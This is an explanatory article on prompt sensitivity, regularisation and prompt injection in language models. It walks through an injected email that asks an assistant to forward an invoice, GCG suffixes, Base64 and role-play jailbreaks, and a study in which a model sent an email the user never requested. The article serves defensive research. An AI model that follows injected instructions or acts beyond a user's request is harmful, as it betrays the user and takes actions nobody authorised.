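# Regularising language models against small input changes, and whether it reduces prompt injection

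## What are prompt injection, prompt sensitivity and regularisation?

Prompt injection is an attack on a language model in which someone places instructions in text that the model reads as data, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when someone rewords or reformats the prompt without changing its meaning. Regularisation adds a penalty or constraint to training that favours one kind of solution, in this case a model whose output stays stable. This might help defend against prompt injection, because if small changes to the input have little effect, an attacker who can add only a little text may have less influence over the output.

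Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to their mailbox to summarise an email about next week's budget meeting. In one version of the email, the sender has mistyped "meeting" as "meetign". In another, the sender has added a line telling the assistant to forward the user's latest invoice to an outside address. Both versions differ only slightly from the clean email, and the user wants the same summary in every case. If the typo causes the model to garble the summary, the model shows prompt sensitivity, whereas if the model forwards the invoice, a prompt injection has succeeded.

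The second failure can happen without malice. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) simulated an email client with Phi-3-medium, an open-weight model from Microsoft, and told the model never to act on requests found in emails. One email, from a colleague planning a team event, asked for a reply to confirm. The user had asked only for a summary, but the model sent the confirmation.

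### How an email reaches the model

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each one, its embedding. The model's layers transform these vectors, with each position drawing on the positions before it, and the last layer yields a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ to an input $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

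$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The typo and the injected line both change the tokens, which changes the embeddings and therefore the probabilities. A typo can have a larger effect than a human reader would expect, because a misspelt word is often split into several unusual tokens where the correct spelling was a single token.

Chat systems label text by its origin, with separate roles for the developer's system message, the user's messages, and documents and tool results. But *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models against injection, explains that a library function then joins all the messages into one string, with marker tokens between the parts. A well-written library prevents an email from forging the real markers, but the email can still imitate them in ordinary characters. Even the real markers are only tokens, and they work only if the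 model has learned to respect them.

Zverev and colleagues contrast this with older parts of computing, where a processor can mark a region of memory as non-executable so that nothing stored there can run as code. They found no such formal barrier in current language models, partly because developers trained them to follow instructions anywhere in the input. Some proposals would add one, such as *ASIDE* (2025), which would separate instructions from data in the model's architecture.

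### Injections and jailbreaks

The attack in the email is an indirect injection, because it arrives through third-party text. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) first described indirect injection and demonstrated it on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. In a direct injection, the user is the attacker and types something meant to override the developer's system prompt. Most work on defences concerns indirect injection, so "prompt injection" refers to that kind below.

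A jailbreak is an attack in which the user tries to make a model give a response it was trained to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon, which are harmful whoever asks for them. In a prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user, and the request may be for an ordinary task, such as forwarding an invoice, that is wrong only because the user didn't ask for it. The model therefore can't catch the injection by recognising dangerous content and has to keep track of where the request came from. For this reason, Zverev and colleagues consider it inadequate to train models only to reject harmful prompts.

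This matters because much of the evidence on smoothing defences comes from jailbreaks. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to search for an effective string of tokens, began as a jailbreak method, and *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to injection. A defence that disrupts such optimised strings could plausibly work against both jailbreaks and injection, but one that strengthens refusals is much less likely to.

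### Attack success and utility

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. It is hard to interpret without a description of the attack. A static attack uses a fixed set of templates written without regard to the defence being tested. An adaptive attack is optimised against the defended model.

Attack success rates can be far higher for optimised attacks such as GCG than for static ones. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to ignore injections, and on one benchmark the success rate of six static templates fell from 95.7% to 0.5%. GCG, run with full access to the trained model's weights, still succeeded in 47.1% of cases. Few real attackers have that access, so GCG is a harsh test, but the static templates are a very lenient one. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues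 (2024) note in *AgentDojo* that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any one specific attack.

Three benchmarks recur in this literature:

- SEP, from Zverev and colleagues, has 9,160 items, each with a task, some data, an unrelated harmless instruction called the probe, and a "witness" word that should turn up in the reply only if the model carried out the probe.
- *AlpacaFarm* (2023) began as a simulator of human preference feedback; injection researchers reuse the 208 of its 805 instructions that come with separate data, plant an order to print a certain word there, and count a success when the reply begins with that word.
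- AgentDojo puts an agent with tools into simulated office, Slack, travel and banking environments, and in its first version pairs 97 user tasks with attacker goals to make 629 security cases.

In one SEP item, the task is to classify the sentiment of a passage about a failed product launch, the probe asks what a group of crows is called, and the witness is "murder". The original score takes the items where the witness appears when the probe is in the instruction, and measures the share of them where the witness is absent when the probe is in the data. Papers on defences usually keep only the second placement and report the share of replies that contain the witness as an ASR. This share can be too high. When Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 replies by hand for *SecPO*, they found 67 false alarms from plain string matching, often because the witness was part of a longer word, as "cat" is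 in "indicate".

AgentDojo avoids the problem by running code that inspects the environment afterwards to check, for example, whether money was transferred or an email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this method over a language-model judge because a good injection might hijack the judge as well.

Attack success rates (ASRs) from different benchmarks are not comparable. In the *Meta-SecAlign* tests, the undefended Llama 3.3 70B model had an ASR of 99.7% on SEP and 14.7% on AgentDojo. An SEP attack succeeds if the model prints a word, which is easier than completing the series of tool calls required in AgentDojo. The SEP test also counted a success if any of six templates worked, whereas the AgentDojo test used a single attack style and repeated the user's request after the untrusted text.

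Utility is how well the model does its legitimate tasks. An ASR can't be interpreted without it, because a model that returns an empty reply to everything has an ASR of zero. Debenedetti and colleagues found that weaker models were often harder to attack, probably because they failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. They measure benign utility, the share of user tasks solved with no attack present, and utility under attack, the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted. Other papers define utility differently. "SEP utility" originally meant how often a model carries out the probe when it is part of the instruction, but in *Meta-SecAlign* it means how often a judge model prefers the model's reply to that of a smaller reference model.

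### How sensitive models are to wording

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) published the best-known early measurement of prompt sensitivity in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. Their tool, FormatSpread, generates equivalent formats for a prompt by varying separators, spacing, capitals and the numbering of options. For each of 53 tasks, they sampled ten formats and calculated the spread, which is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst. The median spread across models and settings was 7.5 percentage points. The often-quoted figure of 76 points is the extreme, from LLaMA-2-13B on one task. The models tested are now old.

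*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, shows that the effect persists in stronger models. It alters the questions of six multiple-choice tests in four ways. Word-level changes include typos, dropped function words, stray spaces and split or merged words. Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase. The fourth group consists of paraphrases by another model, GPT-4o. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging change in each group.

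| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

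Larger models cope better with padding, but scale does little for word-level noise. The noise tested is much heavier than an occasional typo in an email, since by default the typo generator has a 50% chance of altering each word. The largest drop is probably partly due to replies the scoring script could not read. Putting quotation marks around the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 43.5% to 21.9%, and from 33.1% to 10.7% when the prompt included worked examples, which is well below chance. Some changes raise scores, such as padding with spaces, which added 1.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5.

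Average accuracy hides some of the instability, because a question that flips to wrong can be offset by another that flips to right. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variance in correctness into a part due to some questions being harder and a part due to the same question flipping between versions. The flipping accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. There usually isn't a single wording that is bad for every question. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compared four models and attributed 54% of the variability on individual examples to the interaction between the phrasing and the example.

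None of these tests involves an attacker. The changes leave the correct answer unchanged, which Romanou and colleagues checked with a judge model that found five failures among 2,400 altered questions. An injected instruction also leaves the user's task unchanged, but it adds a second task that competes with the first. *Prompt Injection as an Emerging Threat* (Ganiuly and Smaiyl, 2025) makes the same distinction between noise in the wording and a change in what the input directs the model to do.

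### Training with a penalty

Developers change a trained model's behaviour mainly by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly. In the simplest case, the loss is the negative log-probability of the desired response. If that response is a good summary of an email, each training step makes the summary a little more likely.

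Preference training teaches a model to favour one of two responses to the same input. In *SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues use inputs that contain an injection, and train the model to prefer a response to the user's instruction over a response to the injected one. Nobody has to label the pairs by hand, because whoever adds the injection knows which instruction is legitimate.

Regularisation adds a second term to the loss:

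$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda R$$

Here $R$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ is its weight. At $\lambda = 0$, training does not penalise instability. If $\lambda$ is very large, the loss is lowest for a model that gives the same reply to every input, which has no penalty but is useless. Some methods constrain the model itself, for instance by limiting its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. Others compare the model's outputs on two inputs and penalise the difference.

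The usual yardstick for that difference is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical, and large when $P$ gives high probability to something that $Q$ gives very low probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on the clean email the model begins a summary with probability 0.99 and a forwarding command with probability 0.01. The typo changes these to 0.98 and 0.02, and the injected line changes them to 0.30 and 0.70. If $Q$ is the distribution for the clean email and $P$ is the distribution for the altered one, the divergence, using natural logarithms, is about 0.004 for the typo and 2.6 for the injection. The order matters, because swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the figure for the injection to 1.1.

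Preference methods for fine-tuning also commonly use KL divergence, explicitly or implicitly, to keep the new model close to the one training started from, so that it retains its general abilities. This is regularisation too, but it penalises differences between two models' responses to the same input, whereas a stability penalty compares one model's responses to two inputs.

The effect of a stability penalty depends mostly on which two inputs the developer pairs. Pairing the clean email with misspelt or slightly perturbed copies pushes the model towards local smoothness, meaning that any small change to the input changes the output only a little. Pairing it with the copy that contains the forwarding request pushes the model towards injection invariance, meaning that it responds to an injected input as it would if the injection were removed.

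## Why might a smoother model be harder to inject, and where does the argument stop?

The case for smoothness runs as follows:

1. An attacker controls only part of the input, such as one line of an email.
2. That line moves the model's internal vectors some distance from where they would otherwise have been.
3. The output can change by at most that distance multiplied by the model's steepness, meaning how fast the output changes as the vectors move.
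4. Regularisation can lower the steepness.
5. If the model prefers the user's task by a wide enough margin, the attacker's line can then no longer reverse the preference.

The conclusion holds only for changes below a certain size, and the attacker chooses the size.

### A bound on the change in one token's probability

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, derived a version of the third step for language models, in order to explain why two prompts with the same meaning can get different answers. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the vectors that represent the two prompts at some layer, let $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$, and let $\pi(y \mid h)$ be the probability of the next token $y$. Close to $h_0$, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces the model with a straight-line approximation:

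$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^\top \Delta h$$

The gradient $\nabla_h$ lists the slope in each dimension. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product on the right can't exceed the length of the gradient times the length of $\Delta h$, so

$$|\Delta \log \pi(y \mid h)| \lesssim \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|$$

For example, if the gradient has length 0.5 and the prompts lie 2 apart, the token's log probability changes by at most about 1, so its probability changes by a factor of at most about 2.7.

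A change reaches this limit only if it points along the gradient. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the gradient, so a random change would have about 2% of the maximum effect. GCG searches for tokens that line up with the gradient, whereas typos, though not random directions, aren't chosen that way.

The bound is also approximate. The expansion drops terms that grow with the square of the distance, so the bound is least reliable for large changes.

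### What Liu and Chu measured

Liu and Chu tested 11 small models of up to 4 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They took 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests and put them into 12 templates that ask the same thing in different words and layouts. They also used 500 open-ended instructions.

In an image classifier trained for comparison, pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of its layers. In the language models, equivalent prompts moved further apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, on a set of science questions, the distance between them grew from close to zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but the product of distance and gradient still rose, as it did in every model and on every dataset.

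Within each family, models with a higher average bound also scored higher on PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of how often a model gets a question right under one template and wrong under another. Typos usually moved the vectors furthest, followed by spacing, case and punctuation errors, then paraphrases. This fits the Brittlebench results, where word-level noise usually reduced accuracy more than paraphrasing did.

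Liu and Chu tested whether the distance causes the sensitivity by running a model on one prompt, overwriting its vector at a chosen layer with the vector from an equivalent prompt, and letting the remaining layers finish. They compared the result with an ordinary run on the equivalent prompt. For Qwen1.5 4B on the science questions, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without overwriting. It fell to 1.66 when they overwrote the vector a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 at the halfway point and 0.73 at three quarters. All 11 models showed the same pattern.

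This evidence is weaker than it looks. Copying one run's vector into another tends to make the two runs more alike, and a later copy leaves fewer layers in which they can diverge again. Some difference remains, presumably because the copy covers only the last position in the prompt and later layers still use the earlier positions. The templates also kept the meaning fixed, so the experiments tested how these models respond to harmless rewording, not to an attacker.

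The bound implies that penalising only the gradient during training may achieve little. Suppose training doubles the vectors at one layer and halves the weights applied to them. The gradient at that layer halves, which lowers the penalty, but the distance between prompts there doubles. Every output stays the same, so the model is as sensitive as before.

Penalising the gradient at the input embeddings avoids this problem if the developer keeps the embeddings fixed. But a gradient measured at one prompt describes the model only very close to that prompt, and the gradient could be much steeper a little further away. The developer therefore also has to control the distance between prompts, for instance by training the model to represent equivalent prompts similarly, or else limit the gradient everywhere.

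### The Lipschitz constant and the margin

The Lipschitz constant is a limit on the slope everywhere. For a function $g$, it is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le L \cdot d(x, x')$$

for every pair of inputs, where $d$ is a distance between them. For a differentiable function on a domain without gaps or dents, this equals the largest gradient norm found anywhere, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, set out in their review. The inequality is exact and applies to large changes as well as small ones.

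To apply it to the email assistant, let $g$ be the gap between the log probability of the legitimate summary and that of the forwarding command:

$$g(x) = \log p(y_{\text{summary}} \mid x) - \log p(y_{\text{forward}} \mid x)$$

On the clean email the gap is $m$, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A gap of 6 nats means that the summary is about 400 times as likely as the command. If the attacker changes the email from $x$ to $x'$, the definition of $L$ gives

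$$g(x') \ge m - L \cdot d(x, x')$$

The right-hand side is positive when $d(x, x') < m/L$, so no change smaller than $m/L$ can make the model prefer the attacker's command.

This argument comes from work on classifiers. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) gave the safe radius as $m/(\sqrt{2}L)$, where $m$ is the margin between the top two class scores and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores. The $\sqrt{2}$ allows for two scores moving in opposite directions. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) used a separate constant for the difference between each pair of scores, which gives $m/L$, with $L$ now the constant for that pair. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) showed that some function with the same constant loses its whole margin exactly at the edge of the radius, so the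 guarantee can't be improved without knowing more about the model.

A wide margin gives little protection unless $L$ is also low. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the margin of an ordinary image network around one picture. The margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average slope of roughly 146. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 around the same picture. A developer can't widen the radius just by making the model more confident, because multiplying all the log-probability gaps by ten also multiplies both $m$ and $L$ by ten, which leaves the radius unchanged.

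Finding $L$ for a real network is hard. A quick method is to multiply the layers' constants, but this usually gives a figure far above the true one. With 32 layers that each have a constant of 1.5, for example, the product is above 400,000, and a 6-nat margin would then guarantee an unchanged output only for tiny input changes. Ordinary attention layers have no finite constant over unbounded inputs, although some researchers have designed transformers that do. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

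### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant prefers the summary by $m = 6$ nats and that the gap has a Lipschitz constant of $L = 2$. The safe radius is $m/L = 3$. A typo of size 0.5 can reduce the gap by at most 1 nat, so the summary stays at least 5 nats ahead. An injected sentence of size 20 could reduce the gap by up to 40 nats. The bound describes the worst case, so the attack might still fail, but the bound no longer guarantees that it will.

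The guarantee covers the injected sentence only if $L$ is at most $6/20 = 0.3$. If regularisation lowers $L$ to 0.3 for every pair of responses, legitimate changes of size 20 in the data can't overturn a 6-nat preference either. Suppose the sender adds a sentence of that size to say that the meeting has been cancelled, and the model previously preferred "The meeting is next week" to "The meeting is cancelled" by 6 nats. The new sentence can at best produce a tie, so the assistant may still say that the meeting is next week.

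A model could in principle have a constant of 0.3 for the choice between summarising and forwarding, and 2 for the choice between two summaries. But the developer doesn't know which response an attacker will want, and forwarding an invoice is the right response when the user asks for it. A penalty that treats all responses and all parts of the prompt alike can't make this distinction.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proves a related limit for attack success rates. Let $R$ be the share of inputs for which no change within a fixed radius alters the model's decision. If every attack stays within the radius, and the model never does what the attacker wants on a clean input, then

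$$\text{ASR} \le 1 - R$$

If 95% of inputs are stable in this sense, such attacks can succeed on at most the other 5%. Maloyan states that prompt injections and jailbreaks fall outside the radius, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. For these attacks, the thesis has only a curve fitted to data, which Maloyan describes as a hypothesis.

Stability penalties often use KL divergence instead of a margin, and here too there is a limit that works for small changes only. By Pinsker's inequality, if $P$ and $Q$ are the model's distributions over whole responses to two inputs, the probability of any set of responses differs between them by at most

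$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)}$$

In the earlier example with the mistyped and the injected email, the typo produced a divergence of about 0.004, so the probability of forwarding can change by at most about 0.04. The injection produced a divergence of 2.6, for which the formula gives a limit of 1.14. Since no probability can change by more than 1, this limit doesn't constrain how much the injection can change the probability of forwarding.

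A low penalty would guarantee a low attack success rate if it held for every injected input, but that requires the model to be stable against injections in particular. The divergence must also be measured over whole responses. Maloyan notes that averaging it over the tokens of one reference response, which is easier to compute, doesn't directly give this guarantee.

### Measuring distance when someone inserts text

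The worked example simply assigned each change a size. Measuring that size is straightforward for images, because two pictures of the same dimensions can be subtracted pixel by pixel. In an email, an inserted line shifts every later token, so the clean and injected versions no longer match up position by position. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) point out in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* that the usual vector norms assume inputs of a fixed length.

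The distance between two texts here is the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. "Meetign" is 2 edits from "meeting", and adding an injected line of 80 characters takes 80 edits. The count doesn't measure how much the meaning changes, though. Removing "not" and a space from "do not approve the budget" takes 4 edits and reverses the decision, while a faithful paraphrase of the whole email might take hundreds.

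Inside a network the characters have become vectors, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues extend the idea with the ERP distance. This is the smallest total that any alignment of two sequences of vectors can give, where each matched pair adds the distance between its vectors and each unmatched vector adds its length. This let them calculate a Lipschitz constant for small convolutional text classifiers and train the classifiers to keep it at 1. On a test of sorting news articles by topic, they verified that 38.80% of articles were classified correctly and would remain so after any single edit. The figure was 13.93% for any two edits, which is the number needed to swap two adjacent letters, as in "meetign".

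Another approach ignores the alignment and treats the text as a cloud of token vectors. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) compares contexts by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the points of one cloud would have to move to turn it into the other. This works for texts of any length, but it makes the size of an injection depend on the length of the document around it. If an attacker adds 20 tokens to a 980-token email, the added tokens make up 2% of the new cloud and move the email only 2% of the way towards the injection. Adding the same tokens to a 20-token email moves it halfway. A model that was very smooth by this measure would resist short injections in long documents, but for the same reason it would tend to miss a single important clause in a long contract.

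A third option is to turn each text into a single vector meant to capture its meaning. In *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) did this for pairs of emails, some with an injection in one of the two, and measured the drift between the vectors as one minus their cosine similarity. A threshold on the drift separated injected pairs from clean ones with 90.8% to 95.6% accuracy, depending on the model that produced the vectors. This supports the view that a typical injection changes a text's meaning substantially. However, Sekar and colleagues had first fine-tuned those models on labelled clean and injected pairs, so the models were partly trained to produce a large drift for injections.

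Even a good measure of distance wouldn't show which injections work, because a model may represent an injected instruction clearly and still not carry it out. In *MechAudit-40*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared the internal vectors of five open-weight models on matched clean and attacked inputs, covering many kinds of attack, including indirect injection. The shift in the vectors helped detect attacks but didn't establish whether they had succeeded.

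### Local smoothness and injection invariance

The two properties can now be stated more exactly. Write $x$ for the whole input, $u$ for the user's instruction, $c$ for the data, and $c \oplus z$ for the data with an injected instruction $z$. Local smoothness requires that

$$D\big(p(\cdot \mid x'),\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big) \le \delta \quad \text{whenever } d(x, x') \le \varepsilon$$

for some measure of divergence $D$ and small numbers $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$. It covers every kind of change, provided the change is small. Injection invariance requires that

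$$p(\cdot \mid u,\, c \oplus z) \approx p(\cdot \mid u,\, c)$$

for every injected instruction $z$, however long. It covers changes of any size, provided they are of one kind.

The table applies both to the budget email.

| Change | Right response | Local smoothness | Injection invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sender mistypes a word | The same summary | Requires this | Has no bearing |
| The sender adds "not" to a decision | A different summary | Works against this | Has no bearing |
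| The sender adds that the meeting is cancelled | A different summary | Allows this | Allows this |
| An attacker adds a request to forward an invoice | The same summary | Doesn't require this | Requires this |
| The user asks for the invoice to be forwarded | Forward the invoice | Allows this | Allows this |

The last two rows involve nearly the same words and a change of similar size, but they call for opposite responses. They differ in who wrote the request, and a distance between texts doesn't reflect that unless the model represents the source of each token. The SEP benchmark tests whether a model can do this.

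Stability under small input changes and resistance to prompt injection don't imply each other. A model could give nearly the same summary of an email despite typos, yet obey a plainly worded request in that email because its developers trained it to follow clear instructions. Another model could ignore every instruction in its data and still garble a summary because of one misspelt name.

One difficulty specific to injection invariance is deciding what counts as an injection. When a colleague's email asks the reader to confirm attendance, a good summary mentions the request, but a model that responded exactly as if the request were absent would omit it. The user wants the model to report the request without carrying it out, so a strict invariance requirement is slightly too strong in cases like this.

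### Where smoothness could still help

Smoothness is most likely to help against attacks that rely on finely tuned, odd-looking strings. These strings exploit directions in which the model's output changes steeply but which have little to do with meaning, and they are often fragile. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls a jailbreak suffix "k-unstable" if it stops working once $k$ or more of its characters change. In the margin argument, if swapping one token moves the input by at most $s$, each swap can shift the gap by at most $Ls$ nats, so the attacker needs at least $m/(Ls)$ swaps. With $m = 6$ and $s = 1$, lowering $L$ from 2 to 0.5 raises the minimum from 3 swaps to 12. That makes the search harder, but an attacker with room for 20 tokens may still succeed.

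A plainly worded injection works through its meaning, not through such directions. A penalty strong enough to suppress its effect would also suppress the effect of legitimate sentences.

Smoothness is more useful if the model already resists plain injections, because the margin argument can then start from the injected email instead of the clean one. Suppose the summary still has a 4-nat margin when the email contains a plain request to forward the invoice, and the attacker adds tuned tokens that move the input by a further 5. To resist them, the model needs a constant of at most $4/5 = 0.8$. If the argument started from the clean email, the margin would be 6 nats, but the total change could be as large as 25, so the constant would have to be at most $6/25 = 0.24$.

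This kind of help could be of some use in practice, because the trained *Meta-SecAlign* model ignored nearly all static injection templates, but GCG attacks still often succeeded against it.

Smoothness preserves a model's response to an input when that input changes slightly, even if the response is wrong. Brau and colleagues make the general point that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a model obeys a plain injection by a wide margin, making the model smoother will also make it obey slightly reworded versions of that injection.

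## Are models that vary less with wording injected less often?

The margin argument suggests that smoothness helps against some injections, but not how much it helps in practice. A researcher could test this on existing models by measuring how much each model's accuracy changes with wording, running the same injections against all of them, and checking whether the injections succeed less often against the models whose accuracy changes less. No published study appears to have done this. The closest work either varies the prompts in jailbreaks or measures injection without measuring prompt sensitivity.

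### Three quantities that can come apart

Studies in this area report three different things: how much accuracy varies with wording, how much ASR varies with wording, and the average ASR. Brittlebench, for example, measures only the variation in accuracy. The table gives invented results for three models, each tested on ten wordings of the same tasks and ten wordings of the same injections.

| Model | Accuracy, worst to best wording | ASR, least to most effective wording | Average ASR |
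|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79–81% | 97–99% | 98% |
| B | 60–80% | 1–3% | 2% |
| C | 79–81% | 5–65% | 30% |

Models A and C have equally steady accuracy, but injections succeed against A more than three times as often as against C. Models A and B have equally steady attack success rates, but injections nearly always succeed against A and almost never against B. B is the safest of the three, although its accuracy varies the most.

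The average understates the risk for model C. An attacker who can test wordings beforehand will choose the one that works in 65% of cases, and an attacker who can try all ten on the same target will succeed at least that often.

The average ASR also limits how much the ASR can vary. If the average over wordings is $\mu$, the standard deviation across wordings can't exceed

$$\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

The limit is 50 percentage points for $\mu = 0.5$, but only 14 for $\mu = 0.02$ or $\mu = 0.98$. A model that nearly always resists or nearly always obeys injections will therefore have a fairly stable ASR, however sensitive it is to wording in ordinary tasks.

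*Your AI, My Shell* (2025) tested injections against AI coding editors and found that the user's phrasing had little effect on whether an attack succeeded, but the framing of the injected text mattered a good deal. A benchmark that rewords only the user's request could therefore miss the sensitivity to injected text that an attacker exploits.

### Two studies that vary the prompt

Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, tested seven open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Vicuna, Zephyr and Mistral families. They used 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set for jailbreak research, and switched three parts of the prompt on and off:

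- a system message asking the model to be cautious and harmless
- an instruction template telling the model to open with a phrase of agreement if it knew the answer
- the attack itself, which in the main results encoded the request in Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters.

A judge model scored each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful). The team compared each model's scores under different prompts using a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one set of scores tends to be higher than another.

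With the Base64 attack, removing the instruction template changed the results significantly in all seven models. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 96.15% to zero in one Zephyr model, from 85.19% to zero in one Mistral model, and from 1.53% to zero in Llama 3 8B. Removing the system message made a significant difference in four of the six models with usable data. It raised Llama 2's ASR from 22.11% to 31.15% but lowered the Zephyr model's from 96.15% to 92.88%.

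Machado and colleagues conclude that an ASR from a single prompt configuration is a poor guide to a model's safety, and their results support this. The results are much weaker evidence about prompt sensitivity, because the template asks the model to begin by agreeing, which is itself a jailbreak technique and not a harmless rewording.

These results are also a poor basis for comparing models. Without the template, every model's ASR was below 1%, so each model's drop was almost equal to its original ASR. The two would therefore correlate almost perfectly across the seven models simply because of the arithmetic. Some of the ASRs may also be near zero because models this small struggle to decode Base64.

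Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, tested smaller changes to requests on two commercial models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The study began with about 65 requests that each model had refused, such as requests for ransom notes, keylogger code and malware. Heverin altered each request 25 times, for instance by giving the model a role, making the question hypothetical or asking for less detail, and classified the 3,274 replies by hand.

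GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the altered requests and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. But for 27.7% of the original requests, at least one altered version got GPT-4o to produce some or all of the harmful content. For GPT-4.1, the share was 31.8%. If the failures had been spread randomly across the runs, these shares would have been about 67% and 74%, so the failures were concentrated in a minority of requests. The content requested mattered more than the style of alteration. GPT-4.1 gave at least partial help in 24.0% of runs that asked for ransomware text and in none that asked for malware code.

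Heverin calls these prompts injections, but they are jailbreaks. The sample contains only requests that the models initially refused, so the outcome could change only from refusal to compliance. Every success therefore counts as both instability and a successful attack, and the study can't show whether the two are correlated. Some alterations also changed the request itself, and a general description of ransomware may be a reasonable answer to someone who asked for one.

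Some of the instability may not come from wording. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated identical harmful requests and found that models flipped between refusing and complying at a rate of 7.8% with the most deterministic sampling and 19.4% with more random sampling. Heverin did not repeat the unaltered requests, so the results don't show how many of the failures the new wording caused.

### Stability without safety

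A jailbreak study gives the clearest example of a stable but unsafe model. In *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2024) rewrote harmful requests in obscure language and measured how much the attack success rate varied between sets of rewritten prompts. For Vicuna-7B, the variance was zero because every attack succeeded.

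A model can also respond consistently to injections by following all of them. In one paper-reviewing task from *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long documents, six differently constructed injections each had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% against the same model. This model would look perfectly robust if it were judged only by how much its ASR varied.

*GitInject* (2026) tested two injections against an automated coding workflow that used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with ten paraphrases of each written by another model. All 20 paraphrases succeeded in a configuration file, and all 20 failed in the description of a proposed code change. Success depended on the injection's location, and rewording made no difference in either place. Each paraphrase ran only once, in one workflow, so this is an example rather than a general rule.

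In other settings, wording matters a lot. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) varied the wording, position and repetition of injections in scientific papers that Gemini 3 Flash was reviewing, and wording had the largest effect on whether the attack worked. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) compared several phrasings of the same injected request. Most cases hardly changed, but in a smaller group the attacker's preferred outcome became much less likely, especially when the injection explicitly told the model to ignore earlier instructions.

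As with accuracy, changes of this kind can cancel out in the average. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared translated harmful requests with paraphrases in 44 languages. Paraphrasing raised the average ASR of Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model, by only 1.89 percentage points, from 9.3% to 11.2%. But the paraphrases were more successful than the translations for 4,554 combinations of language and request, and less successful for 2,603. This was also a jailbreak test, but the same cancellation could occur in injection tests.

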